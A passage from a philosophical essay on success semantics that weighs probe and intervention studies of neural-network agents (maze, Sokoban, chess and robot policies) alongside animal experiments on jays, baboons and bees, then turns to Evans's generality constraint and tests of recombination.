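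*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that had to find their way through virtual copies of real houses without sight or touch. Each agent received the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading, and could move forward 25 cm, turn by 10 degrees or stop. In houses they had never been in, the agents reached the goal 95% of the time, mostly by following walls. Agents without memory almost never reached it.

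The agents had no sensor for collisions, but an agent that tries to move forward and finds its position unchanged has probably hit something. A linear probe on the agent's memory classified whether the last move had caused a collision with 98% accuracy on held-out data, against 50% for guessing. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96%.

A larger network could also draw a rough floor plan from the agent's memory. The researchers scored each plan by dividing the area where the predicted and true layouts overlapped by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. Some plans correctly included walls the agent had never touched. But as Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge, the network that drew the plans had learned what houses are usually like. If an agent followed one wall, the network could add a parallel wall to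 make a corridor, whether or not the agent's memory contained the second wall.

The researchers therefore also tested whether an agent could use the memory. After each first agent reached its goal, they copied its memory into a second agent at the starting point and gave it the same goal. The first agents' paths were 62.9% as efficient as the shortest route, and the second agents' were 85.0%. Second agents that began with an empty memory, or with one produced by an untrained network on the same route, did about 13 points worse than those with a trained agent's memory. So 13 points is a fairer estimate of what the memory's contents contributed than the full 22-point difference between first and second agents.

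The second agents cut out detours and sometimes crossed parts of the floor that the first agent had never visited. The memory was equally helpful for getting back from the goal to the start. We would expect this of a belief about the layout of a house, which should be useful in either direction, whereas a stored list of turns would help much less on the way back.

The transfer still doesn't show that the first agent used a map. The researchers trained the second agent to use the memories it received, so it may have learned to extract information that the first agent never used. They showed separately that the first agent depends on a long memory, since its performance improved as its memory span increased to about 1,000 steps. But that could be because it needed to remember which walls it had already followed.

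They found no conclusive evidence of a map in the memories of agents that could see. They guess that sight makes simpler strategies possible, and that an agent that can see a doorway has less need to remember it. If so, we should look for beliefs about hidden things in agents that have to act on what they can't see, as Clayton and Dickinson did with jays that had buried food.

### The size of a block

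In an older example from robotics, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a block to a series of target positions. The size of the block, among other things, varied from one episode to the next. After five seconds of handling, the policy's memory was enough to predict correctly, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

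A particular way of moving the fingers is useful if and only if the block is about the right size, so success depends on the block's size. On the real robot, the policy with memory managed a median of 13 turns in a row, compared with 3.5 and 3 for two versions whose policies had no memory. Each median comes from only ten trials, and the policy with memory ranged from 1 to 50 turns. In a simulation where nothing varied, a policy without memory learned just as well, which suggests that memory helps the hand adapt to what it is holding. But we can't tell whether the information about size made the difference, because the memory may also have recorded how slippery the block was or how the hand's joints behaved.

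Newer robots rely on memory in a similar way. The policy in *Learning to infer and manipulate through distributed whole-arm interaction* (2026) controls a soft arm without direct measurements of the object's position or its contact with the arm, so it has to combine many observations. A probe could test whether the policy's memory contains the object's position.

### Carrying information and using it

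A tree's rings carry information about past rainfall, but the tree does nothing with it, and nobody would say that the tree believes there was a drought. A network can also carry information without using it. The untrained networks in the Atari tests carried more information about the state of the game than most of the trained policies, yet they had no skill. Ramsey's recipe correctly assigns them no beliefs, since they have no successful actions from which to work out a content. It also correctly assigns the maze agent no beliefs about the drifting quantities, because although the agent's memory contained many bits about them, none of its actions was useful because of those quantities.

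Decodable information is therefore not sufficient for belief, and it can also mislead us about a belief's content. A probe could read the ball's height from a Pong network that tracked only the opponent's paddle, since that paddle follows the ball. We could check for this by training the probe on ordinary games and testing it on games in which the opponent stands still.

A failed probe doesn't rule out belief either, because the probe may be too simple. Suppose two units in a network can each be on (1) or off (0), and the ball is high when exactly one of them is on. A linear probe gives each unit a weight and adds the weights of the units that are on. The total must be above some threshold t when the ball is high and below t when it is low. With both units off, the total is 0, so t must be above 0. Each weight must be above t, because the ball is high when either unit is on alone. But then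 the two weights also add up to more than t, so the probe wrongly classifies the ball as high when both units are on. No choice of weights works, although the next layer of the network could combine the two units correctly. Something similar seems to happen in real networks. In one layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a small neural network given the same activity scored 0.91.

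We can't solve this just by using more powerful probes, because the more computation a probe does itself, the less we can learn from its success about the network it reads. A large enough probe could learn to find the ball in the raw picture, and its success would show only that the picture contains a ball.

If we defined belief only by what we can decode, the definition would depend on our choice of probe. Success semantics avoids this because it looks at what the rest of the agent can use. If the layers that choose the move can use the information about the ball, it doesn't matter whether a linear probe can recover it. A perfect probe score doesn't make the information a belief if those layers don't use it.

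Probes can still help us apply the theory by showing where in a network to look for a belief. For the Pong policy that can have the goal of either returning the ball or letting it through, we could train a probe for the ball's height under one goal and test it under the other. If the probe still worked, the network would be encoding the height the same way under both goals, as it should if one belief serves two desires. If it failed, the network might have a separate code for each goal. But even a probe that worked under both goals could be reading activity that neither action depends on. To rule that out, we would have to change the activity and see whether the paddle moved differently.

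## Changing internal states to see whether behaviour follows

We can overwrite any number in a neural network while it runs, an edit called an intervention. We can't easily alter a jay's memory of its buried worms.

Changing an internal state directly comes closer to testing success semantics than the other methods do, because Whyte's formula is about what a state would cause an agent to do in combination with different desires. Changing an agent's surroundings may change many of its internal states at once, and a probe shows only that a state varies with some fact. An intervention changes the state itself and leaves the surroundings, the goal and the weights unchanged.

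### A box in the wrong cupboard

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with cupboard A at the left end and cupboard B at the right end. It has seen someone put a box in B and shut the door. We can give it the goal of fetching the box or of staying away from it. Using a probe, we have found one pattern in the robot's memory that occurs when the box is in A and another when it is in B. We now replace the B pattern with the A pattern.

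If the A pattern is a belief that the box is in A, the robot should do whatever would succeed if the box were there. When its goal is to fetch the box, it should go left and find an empty cupboard. When its goal is to stay away, it should go right, straight to the box. It fails both times, as someone who falsely believed the box was in A would.

We also need a goal unrelated to the box, such as reaching a charger at the right-hand end. The table shows where the robot should go, depending on what the A pattern does.

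| What the A pattern does | Fetch the box | Avoid the box | Reach the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | Left | Right |
| Represents the box as being in A | Left | Right | Right |
| Commands a move to the left | Left | Left | Left |
| Reverses the robot's goal | Left | Right | Left |

If the robot went left after the edit regardless of its goal, that would be the clearest evidence against a belief. If the edit had no effect, the robot might not use the pattern, or might have a second record of the box that we had missed. We should also try random edits of the same size, in case any disturbance sends the robot left.

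There are several ways to write a pattern in. We can set a number by hand, or copy activity from another run in which the box really was in A. We can also use a probe's weights w, which point in the direction that the probe associates with A, and add some multiple of them to the network's activity h:

h′ = h + αw

### Moving the cheese inside a maze policy

Langosco and colleagues also trained policies to find cheese in mazes, always with the cheese near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was somewhere else after training, a policy sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of these policies for a record of the cheese's position (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*).

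About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that lines up with the layout of the maze. In 11 channels, the numbers were high where the cheese was. When the researchers set one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage to a large positive value, the policy often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although they couldn't steer it to every part of the maze.

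To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the policy was to take a typical step on the direct route to a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

A value set by hand may never occur in normal play, and copying activity from another maze reduces this problem. At the junction where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide, copying the 11 channels changed the policy's preferred move in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore affect the policy mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

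If the policy is looking for cheese, going to a square is useful if and only if the cheese is there, so by Ramsey's recipe a high number in one of these channels means that the cheese is on the matching square. But the policy never does anything with cheese except go to it, so the number could equally well be an instruction to go to that square. Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal. Their edits cover only the first column of our table, where the belief and command readings predict the same move.

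Another of their results slightly supports the belief reading. They calculated how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity. When they subtracted this difference, the policy often behaved as if the cheese were hidden, but adding the difference a second time did not make it seek cheese more. If the pattern were a desire for cheese, we might expect the second addition to strengthen it, whereas repeating information the policy already has adds nothing.

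### Rerouting a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by a model-free method. Their probes could predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted from which side the agent would next step onto each square. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the agent used the time to improve its plan.

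They then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They tried to make it take the long one by adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

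| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns varied greatly in how well they worked, and some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the agent's activity along the short route. But the probes' patterns did better at every layer, which is strong evidence that the agent uses the routes the probes found.

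### Plans and beliefs

These routes are plans that represent what the agent will do. A plan is neither true nor false, although it may rest on a false belief. After the edit, the agent took a longer route and still solved the level, so the edit didn't necessarily make it wrong about where anything was. If the researchers had instead inserted a false position for a box, we would expect the agent to try to push a box that wasn't there.

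Ramsey's recipe doesn't separate plans from beliefs. Taking the long route is useful if and only if it leads to the target, so the plan to take it would be a belief that it leads there. Whyte's formula does separate them, because a plan already depends on what the agent wants. If the goal changed to keeping boxes off the targets, the agent would need a new plan, but its belief about where a box is could stay the same.

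The pattern for "never" could still have worked by making the agent falsely believe that the short route was closed. We could test this by adding the pattern for "no box will leave this square" and checking whether the agent also stops walking there. A belief that there is a wall should affect both walking and pushing, whereas a plan not to push a box there needn't affect walking.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar Sokoban agent whose plans can be read directly from individual channels. Of its 96 channels, 59 held routes and 8 marked things on the board, mostly targets but sometimes boxes or the agent. These 8 are the most obvious candidates for beliefs.

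Taufeeque and colleagues edited several groups of channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked 99.7% of the time for channels that summarise the next move, 86.3% for channels that hold the boxes' routes, and 53.2% for channels that hold the agent's own route. The edits to the next-move channels reveal the least about belief, because a channel that summarises the next move is almost a command. They did not report a success rate for the eight channels that mark things on the board.

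They erased what these eight channels and 29 others without routes had stored from the previous step. The agent's success rate fell by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% when they erased the same number of route channels. The board was in full view, so the network could work out the positions again from the picture. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that the agent makes little use of where things are.

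Their experiment with walls comes closest to editing a belief. When a planned route runs into a wall, the activity there becomes negative. The negative activity spreads back along the route and weakens it, so the agent can try another. In one level, the researchers made the negative activity positive, and the agent's plan went straight through the wall. In a larger test, the same edit stopped the nearby part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold long-term plans and in 48.9% of cases for channels that hold short-term plans.

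The agent planned as it should have if there had been no wall. But a positive value in these channels also means "push the box this way", so the edit may have removed information about the wall, added part of a plan, or both. Setting the value to zero would have been a cleaner test.

We can also look for beliefs in the network's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues found weights that extend a route by one square in the direction of each push, so they encode where a push will move a box. This is part of a model of the environment, which the agent learned by a model-free method. The theorem about agents with many goals did not establish whether a network contains such a model and uses it, but here at least part of one helps to build the agent's plans. That part corresponds to the kind of belief that Heyes and Dickinson looked for in rats, a belief about what an action causes.

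### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally searches through possible continuations, but its policy network can also choose a move from the current position without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this network considers future moves. In one of the paper's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

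For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on a weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced its activity at one square with its activity at that square on the altered board. In the tenth of Leela's 15 layers, doing this at the square that White's second move would reach (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Excluding the square that the first move reaches and the one they had changed, the most sensitive remaining square gave an average reduction of 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

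They also cut a single link that carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds by more than 1.5, which would lower a probability of 50% to below 18%. They had selected 22,500 hard puzzles that Leela could solve, so the results may not apply to ordinary positions.

The network might play White's rook move later, so the edited state is closer to a plan than to a belief. Black's reply would be a better candidate for a belief, because White doesn't choose it. But editing the state at the squares of Black's reply had no unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing Black's best reply doesn't make White's first move worse.

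Jenner and colleagues also measured the edits' effect by how much less likely the right move became, which doesn't show that the edits redirected the network's choice. To pass the kind of test we applied to the robot in the corridor, Leela would have to choose the move that would be right on the altered board.

### The right answer and the wrong move

Even when a network has the right information, something else may determine what it does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the right move but it output a different one. Most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quieter move. Repeating the earlier tests on these puzzles revealed the same signs that Leela was looking ahead.

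Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding the solution. They edited the network's activity so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the edit but failed 129 that it had solved before. With the edit, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the edit did more than recover solutions the network had already found.

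People sometimes act against their beliefs too, so the network's information about the position could still be a belief despite these failures. But the failures show that editing a belief might have no effect because a stronger influence controls the move.

Robot policies that follow written instructions have a similar problem. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that changing the instruction altered the tested policies' internal activity, but the robots often failed to switch to the new target even though it could still be decoded. A probe could therefore identify the object the robot was supposed to pick up while the robot was reaching for another one.

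*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tests a robot policy with objects in new places. The original policy reached the named object in 42 of 200 attempts. Strengthening the influence of the object's location in the image raised this to 89, removing a direct effect of the instruction on the robot's movement raised it to 75, and doing both raised it to 105. The policy evidently had information about where the object was, but a direct link from the instruction to a movement often overrode this information. This resembles the rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit, although it may still know what the lever produces.

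### What an edit can get wrong

An edit can produce activity that never occurs in the network's normal use. Even copied activity may conflict with the rest of the network, for example if one part registers the cheese on the left and another registers it on the right. The resulting behaviour may be a malfunction rather than a response to a false belief.

Comparing an edit with both a random edit and normal behaviour helps us judge its effect. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), amplifying one internal feature made a robot lift a bowl 0.9 cm higher than usual, and 2.2 cm higher than amplifying a random feature did. Amplifying the random feature therefore seems to have lowered the lift by about 1.3 cm. Without the comparison to normal behaviour, we might have thought the chosen feature had more than twice the effect it did.

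An edit can also act at the wrong time. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes a change to a robot policy's weights that affected the gripper when the robot was letting go of an object too early. The change affected the gripper just as much when the robot was approaching an object, and it closed the gripper at the start of 94% of attempts. Adding a condition for when the edit should apply reduced this to 9%. If we saw only the attempts in which the robot held on for longer, we might credit the robot with a new belief about when to let go.

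It is harder to tell whether an edit has changed a belief, a desire or both. Mini and colleagues also made their maze policy more likely to go to the top right-hand corner, using a pattern they found by comparing the network's activity in an ordinary maze and in one with a path to the extreme corner. They suggest that the pattern gives the corner a higher priority, which would make the pattern more like a desire. But because the mazes differ in whether they have such a path, the edit may have given the policy a false belief that one exists. Similarly, an edit that makes Leela less concerned about threats could make it accept more danger or underestimate the danger.

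*ReEnvision* (2026) isolates one input well. The same frozen policy produces two sequences of actions from the same observation, task and random noise, and only an input that the paper calls the "belief" differs. This can show that the policy is sensitive to that input, but not that its response is appropriate, since a robot that turned round whenever the input changed would also be sensitive to it. *RoboIRS* (2026) steers robots towards internal states that predict successful actions. Even if this makes a robot more successful, it doesn't put a representation of any particular fact into the robot, so we can't check whether the robot acts as it should if that fact were true.

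Most of these agents can also see evidence that contradicts the edit. The maze policy receives a new picture of the real cheese at every step, which could undo the edit. Bush and colleagues repeated part of their edit at every step. *Compact but Moving* (2026) examines a related problem in learned simulators, which is whether a correction to the simulator's state keeps working as the simulator runs on by itself.

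A better experiment would edit the agent's memory of something it can no longer see. In the T-shaped maze that Lambrechts and colleagues used, we could wait until the agent was halfway along the corridor and reverse its memory of where the treasure is. If the memory contains a belief about the treasure, the agent should keep walking as before and then turn the wrong way at the junction. If we had also trained it to avoid the treasure on request, the same edit should make it walk into the treasure when asked to avoid it.

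## The generality constraint and tests of recombination

Reversing the maze agent's memory of the treasure would change where the agent believes the treasure is, but not what it believes is there. This assumes that the agent's belief has separate parts for the treasure and its place. The British philosopher Gareth Evans held that all thoughts have parts of this kind. According to his generality constraint, proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is empty can also think that the kettle is empty and that the bath is hot. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that the kettle is a prime number.

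Evans's reason was that thinking that the kettle is hot uses two separate abilities. One is the ability to think about the kettle, which we also use when we think that it is empty. The other is the ability to think of something as hot, which we also use when we think that the bath is hot. If these abilities are separate, a thinker who has them needs nothing more to combine them in a new way. Evans was not claiming that thoughts are sentences written in the brain.

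*Varieties of the generality constraint* points out that Evans meant his principle as a constraint on theories of human thought, and that later philosophers turned it into a test of which creatures have concepts. Success semantics has a similar history, since its defenders developed it for creatures they already assumed had beliefs.

### Success conditions have no parts

In a 1981 paper, Evans imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, enough for 100 sentences. One speaker might understand it through 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence, and another through 20, one for each name and each predicate.

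We can imagine two jays that differ in the same way. Each can remember any of ten foods as being in any of ten places. The first jay has 100 unrelated states, one for worms by the oak, one for worms by the fence, and so on. The second has ten states for foods and ten for places, and combines them. When either jay looks for worms by the oak, the search succeeds if and only if there are worms there. Whyte's formula therefore gives both jays the same 100 possible beliefs. A success condition belongs to a whole state, and we can't tell from the condition whether the state has parts.

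The jays would differ in how they learn and in what they lose through injury. If the second jay learns to recognise an eleventh place, it can immediately remember any of the ten foods as being there, while the first has to acquire ten new states. If an injury destroys the second jay's state for worms, it loses all ten of its possible beliefs about where worms are. Evans proposed looking for patterns like these to tell his two speakers apart.

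A defender of success semantics might still need beliefs and desires to have parts in order to explain how they combine. Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds*, considers someone who decides not to water his new plants because he believes that it will rain here today. The belief leads to that decision because it and his desire are both about water. If he believed that it would rain somewhere else, or next week, he would probably decide differently. Carruthers concludes that a creature has beliefs and desires only if these states have parts and its decisions are sensitive to those parts.

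This is a good account of how a decision might work, but Whyte's formula doesn't require it. The first jay could have a separate connection from each of its 100 states to each of its desires. That would be wasteful, so Carruthers's explanation is more likely for a creature with many beliefs and desires than for one with three or four of each.

### How much recombination to require

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that many theorists count a representation as a concept only if it can recombine freely with others. This gives anyone who thinks that beliefs consist of concepts a reason to apply Evans's constraint to all beliefs.

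Carruthers thinks the generality constraint is too strong. In his view, people can combine any concept with any other because they can suppose things. A child who supposes that a banana is a telephone, for example, makes dialling movements and talks as if Grandma had answered. But supposing is useful only to a creature that can already draw conclusions and make plans, so he thinks it must have evolved in creatures that already had minds. His weaker version requires only that a creature that can think that a is F can also think that some other thing is F, and that a has some other property.

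Evans's constraint requires much more than Carruthers's version. With ten things and ten properties, it requires all 100 thoughts. Carruthers's version can be met with 20, if each thing is combined with two properties and each property with two things. Those 20 could fall into five closed groups, each with two things and two properties. A creature with such a mind could think that food was near or far and that a rival was strong or weak, but never that a rival was near.

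*Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) argues that minds made up entirely of specialised modules, including the kind Carruthers proposes, can't satisfy the generality constraint and so can't have concepts. Carruthers could accept that such minds don't meet Evans's constraint but deny that having concepts requires meeting it. He would still have to explain why recombination within a small group of concepts is enough, since the reason for requiring recombination was to show that an ability is separate from those it is usually exercised with.

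The philosopher Elisabeth Camp asks how much an animal uses its ability to recombine representations. An animal might be able to represent many combinations, but only when something in front of it prompts it. Camp thinks the ability matters much more in an animal that can think about what is absent, for instance when it works out how to bring about a situation that does not yet exist.

In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen don't require beliefs to have sentence-like structure. Like Sterelny, they require a belief to be decoupled from any one response, but they also require it to combine with other information and with different motives. Harry's belief that the sun is shining can lead him to go to the beach if he wants a tan, or to stay at home if he is worried about skin cancer. The belief combines as a whole, so it needn't have separate parts. They add that a state can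 be more or less like a belief, depending on how closely it is tied to a response.

One of their examples is an animal that may meet one of these requirements but not another. When a predator approaches on foot, a piping plover with a nest nearby pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away. The bird can learn that a particular person who has come close without attacking is harmless. If it can learn this about any of several people, and can also learn that any of them is dangerous, it may well meet Carruthers's version of the constraint. But it has only one response to a predator near its nest, so Starzak and Newen deny that its representation of the predator is a belief. Whyte's formula gives the same result, since the state serves only one response.

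### Baboons that hear the wrong scream

Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney studied a group of about 80 baboons in Botswana, including 20 to 25 adult females. The females form a stable ranking by family, so every female in family B ranks above every female in family C. The members of each family are also ranked, from B1 down in family B. A female gives threat-grunts only to those below her and fear-barks only to those above her. Each baboon has a recognisable voice.

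*Primate social knowledge and the origins of language* (Seyfarth and Cheney, 2007) describes experiments that played recorded calls through a hidden loudspeaker. Some sequences fitted the ranking, such as B2 grunting and C3 giving fear-barks. Others reversed it, with C3 grunting and B2 giving fear-barks. Listeners looked towards the loudspeaker for longer when the sequence reversed the ranking. They did not look longer when the researchers added grunts from A1, who outranked both females and could have been frightening B2.

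The two main sequences involve the same females and the same kinds of call, and differ only in who threatens whom. A baboon that registered only "B2", "C3", "threat" and "fear" would have no reason to respond to them differently. To tell the sequences apart, the listeners must connect each caller with her role.

In 2003, the researchers tested rank and kinship together. For Bergman, Beehner and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Classification by Rank and Kinship in Baboons*, the question was whether baboons group the ranked females into families. If B3 rises above B1, only their own family changes, but if C3 rises above B1, all of family C may be about to overtake family B. Frith, in *Who's Who on the Savannah*, reports that the study used calls from 19 adult females and gives the average time that listeners spent looking towards the sound:

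| Simulated quarrel | Average look |
|---|---|
| Fits the ranking | 1.4 seconds |
| Reverses ranks within a family | 2.0 seconds |
| Reverses ranks between families | 4.2 seconds |

The researchers chose females from large and small families to control for how far apart they ranked, so a bigger gap in rank doesn't explain the longer looks. Surprise at rank reversals in general doesn't explain them either, since both kinds of reversal contradicted the ranking.

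Looking towards a loudspeaker has no obvious success condition, so success semantics doesn't help much in interpreting these results. It helps more with another experiment. After one female had threatened another, the researchers played the victim a friendly grunt from a close relative of her attacker. Over the next hour, she behaved less submissively towards both the attacker and that relative, but no differently towards the rest of their family. A grunt from a high-ranking female in another family did not have this effect. Relaxing around the attacker is useful if and only if the attacker is no longer hostile. To infer from the grunt that the hostility is over, the victim seems to combine a memory of who threatened her with knowledge of who is related to whom.

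Seyfarth and Cheney conclude that baboons' social knowledge is a system of distinct elements that combine by rules, and that our ancestors had such a system before they had language. They connect this with Fodor's language of thought. Camp agrees that the baboons' knowledge has structure but thinks a much more limited format could provide that structure. Suppose a baboon has something like a family tree, with the families arranged from left to right by rank and the females within each family ordered the same way. The tree shows both who outranks whom and who belongs to which family. It cannot show that female B1 is hungry, or that either B1 or female C3 is pregnant.

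Camp's reading fits the evidence better, because the experiments test only rank, kinship and recent quarrels. A tree also meets Carruthers's version of the constraint, since any female can occupy any position. But instead of using a tree, a baboon might have learned the order of each pair separately, which would mean 190 pairs for 20 females and 300 for 25. We could look for the pattern Evans described by waiting until C3 had really overtaken B1. If the listeners were then no longer surprised to hear C3's sisters threaten B1, they would be using something like the tree.

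The evidence also comes from only a few species. In *Third-Party Ranks Knowledge in Wild Vervet Monkeys*, Borgeaud, van de Waal and Bshary (2013) found that females in three groups of vervets looked longer at simulated rank reversals, but the experiment did not cover kinship. *Insights into the evolution of social systems and species from baboon studies* adds that most research on baboons' social knowledge concerns one species with an unusually steep hierarchy, and that other baboon species respond differently to social information.

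### Bees that find a new route

A honeybee that has found food dances in the hive to tell other bees where the food is. She moves in a figure of eight, and the angle between the middle stretch and vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun. At midday in the Northern Hemisphere, an angle of 30 degrees to the right of vertical means the food is 30 degrees west of south. The number of waggles gives the distance. Scouts also dance to advertise new nest sites, so a bee can pair the same location with food or with a home.

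Carruthers thinks that bees have beliefs, mainly because of how they navigate. Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught bees that were about to leave for a feeder, carried them to random places some distance from the hive, and tracked them by radar. A released bee first flew in the direction that would have taken it from the hive to the feeder. It then looped, as if looking for something familiar, and flew straight either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive.

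By Ramsey's recipe, the first flight rests on a false belief, because it would have succeeded only if the bee had still been at the hive. The later flight to the feeder is better evidence of recombination. Suppose that the feeder is 300 metres east of the hive and that the bee recognises a tree 400 metres north of the hive. The direct route from the tree is 500 metres long and runs about 37 degrees east of south. The bee may never have flown it, but can work it out by adding the route from the tree to the hive to the route from the hive to the feeder:

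(0, −400) + (300, 0) = (300, −400)

Carruthers thinks such flights require a memory organised like a map. Even if the bee has no map and has only learned the way home from each landmark, it must combine two stored routes to fly straight to the feeder. Ten known places would allow 90 journeys from one to another, far more than a bee is likely to have practised.

In an older experiment by James and Carol Gould, bees learned to visit weak sugar solutions on a lake shore and on a boat in the middle of the lake, both at the same distance from the hive. The Goulds then made both solutions much stronger, and both sets of bees danced back at the hive. Many of the bees that followed the dances flew to the shore, but none flew to the boat. When the Goulds moved the boat towards the far shore, more bees flew to it, so the bees were not just avoiding water. They seem to have compared the place indicated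 by the dance with what they knew about the lake. Carruthers reports that Srinivasan and colleagues later got the same result by chance, while studying how bees measure distance. By contrast, other scientists have found it hard to repeat an early experiment in which displaced bees flew directly to food when they could see a landmark.

He also considers whether bees might have an entirely separate system for each kind of behaviour. He replies that a bee would need at least five such systems, for scouting, returning home, dancing and so on, and that each would have to repeat the same demanding calculations. This makes a shared store of information likely, though evolution doesn't always produce the more efficient design.

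In *Do honeybees have concepts?*, Aguilera Dreyse (2011) argues that bees fail the generality constraint. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, Carruthers (2012) maintains that every well-motivated version of the constraint supports the claim that invertebrates have concepts. Much of this dispute is about which version to use. The experiments show that bees combine places with other places, and goals with places, but give no sign that a bee can use its representation of a lake outside navigation. This evidence is enough to satisfy Carruthers's version of the constraint, but it falls well short of satisfying Evans's.

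Maps and sentences both have parts that we can rearrange. If we move the symbol for a lake to the other side of a map, the map represents a different landscape, but the symbol still means a lake. Camp uses this point to argue that thought can be systematic without being sentence-like. Maps do have limitations. For example, they can't easily show that food is in one of two places without showing which.

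### Thinking that something is not there

Bermúdez thinks that only creatures with language can think about thoughts, and in *The Limits of Thinking Without Words* (2007) he works out what this excludes. On his view, an animal without language can change its beliefs when the evidence changes, but only in a more primitive way, since it can't ask whether a belief is well supported. It can recognise what others see and what they are trying to get, but not what they believe.

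Bermúdez extends this limit to negation. As Butterfill presents the argument, thinking that the cat is not here requires the ability to think about how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another, which in turn requires the ability to think about sentences. The same argument is supposed to cover "or", "every", "possibly" and the tenses. Since ordinary inference depends on these, Bermúdez grants animals only simpler substitutes. One is protonegation, which applies to a property rather than a whole thought. For example, a squirrel could represent a hole as empty without being able to think that it is false that the hole contains a nut.

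Success semantics doesn't determine which of these the squirrel thinks. Leaving the hole alone is useful if and only if there is no nut in it, and that condition is the same however the squirrel represents it. To find out, we would need to know what else the squirrel could do with the negative part of its thought.

Butterfill objects to both steps of the argument. On the first step, Bermúdez accepts that the thought that the cat is not here isn't about truth in the way that it is about the cat. If the thinker has to use an ability to think about truth, we need to know how she uses it. If she only has to have the ability, it is unclear why a thought that never uses it should depend on it. For the second step, Bermúdez considers various things that might carry our thoughts when we think about them and rejects all but sentences. But he also admits that we have little idea what carries thought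 in animals, so he can hardly rule out whatever does.

Protonegation could still describe what some animals do, but these objections remove the reason for thinking that an animal without language could do no better. Experiments are needed to find out whether one can, and a test of recombination would help. An animal with full negation should be able to apply it to anything new it learns to recognise, while one with only a few learned opposites, such as full and empty, would have to learn each new opposite separately.

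### The fourth cell

We can control which combinations a machine has met. Suppose a robot watches someone put either a ball or a glass into one of two cupboards, and then has to fetch it. Balls need a firm grip and glasses a gentle one. We train the robot on three of the four combinations of object and cupboard and hold out the fourth.

| | Left cupboard | Right cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Go left, grip firmly | Go right, grip firmly |
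| Glass | Go left, grip gently | Withheld |

A robot that has stored three whole responses has none for a glass on the right. Its two closest stored cases, the glass on the left and the ball on the right, are equally close. If it copies the first, it will go to an empty cupboard, and if it copies the second, it will crush the glass. A robot with separate states for the object and the place should go right and grip gently on its first attempt.

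Yet the robot could also pass with two reflexes, one that sets its direction according to the cupboard and one that sets its grip according to the object. The reflexes are independent, so it would be odd to say that the robot had put together the thought that the glass is on the right. We can make the test harder by putting an object in each cupboard and asking for one of them. "Glass on the left, ball on the right" contains the same elements as "ball on the left, glass on the right", much as the baboons' two sequences had the same callers and calls, so the robot now has to connect each object with its place.

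Withholding a combination of goal and place tests something else. Suppose that a score of +1 means going right and −1 means going left. The robot has learned to fetch a box from either side and to avoid a box on the left, and the withheld combination is avoiding a box on the right.

| | Box on the left | Box on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch it | −1 | +1 |
| Avoid it | +1 | Withheld (should be −1) |

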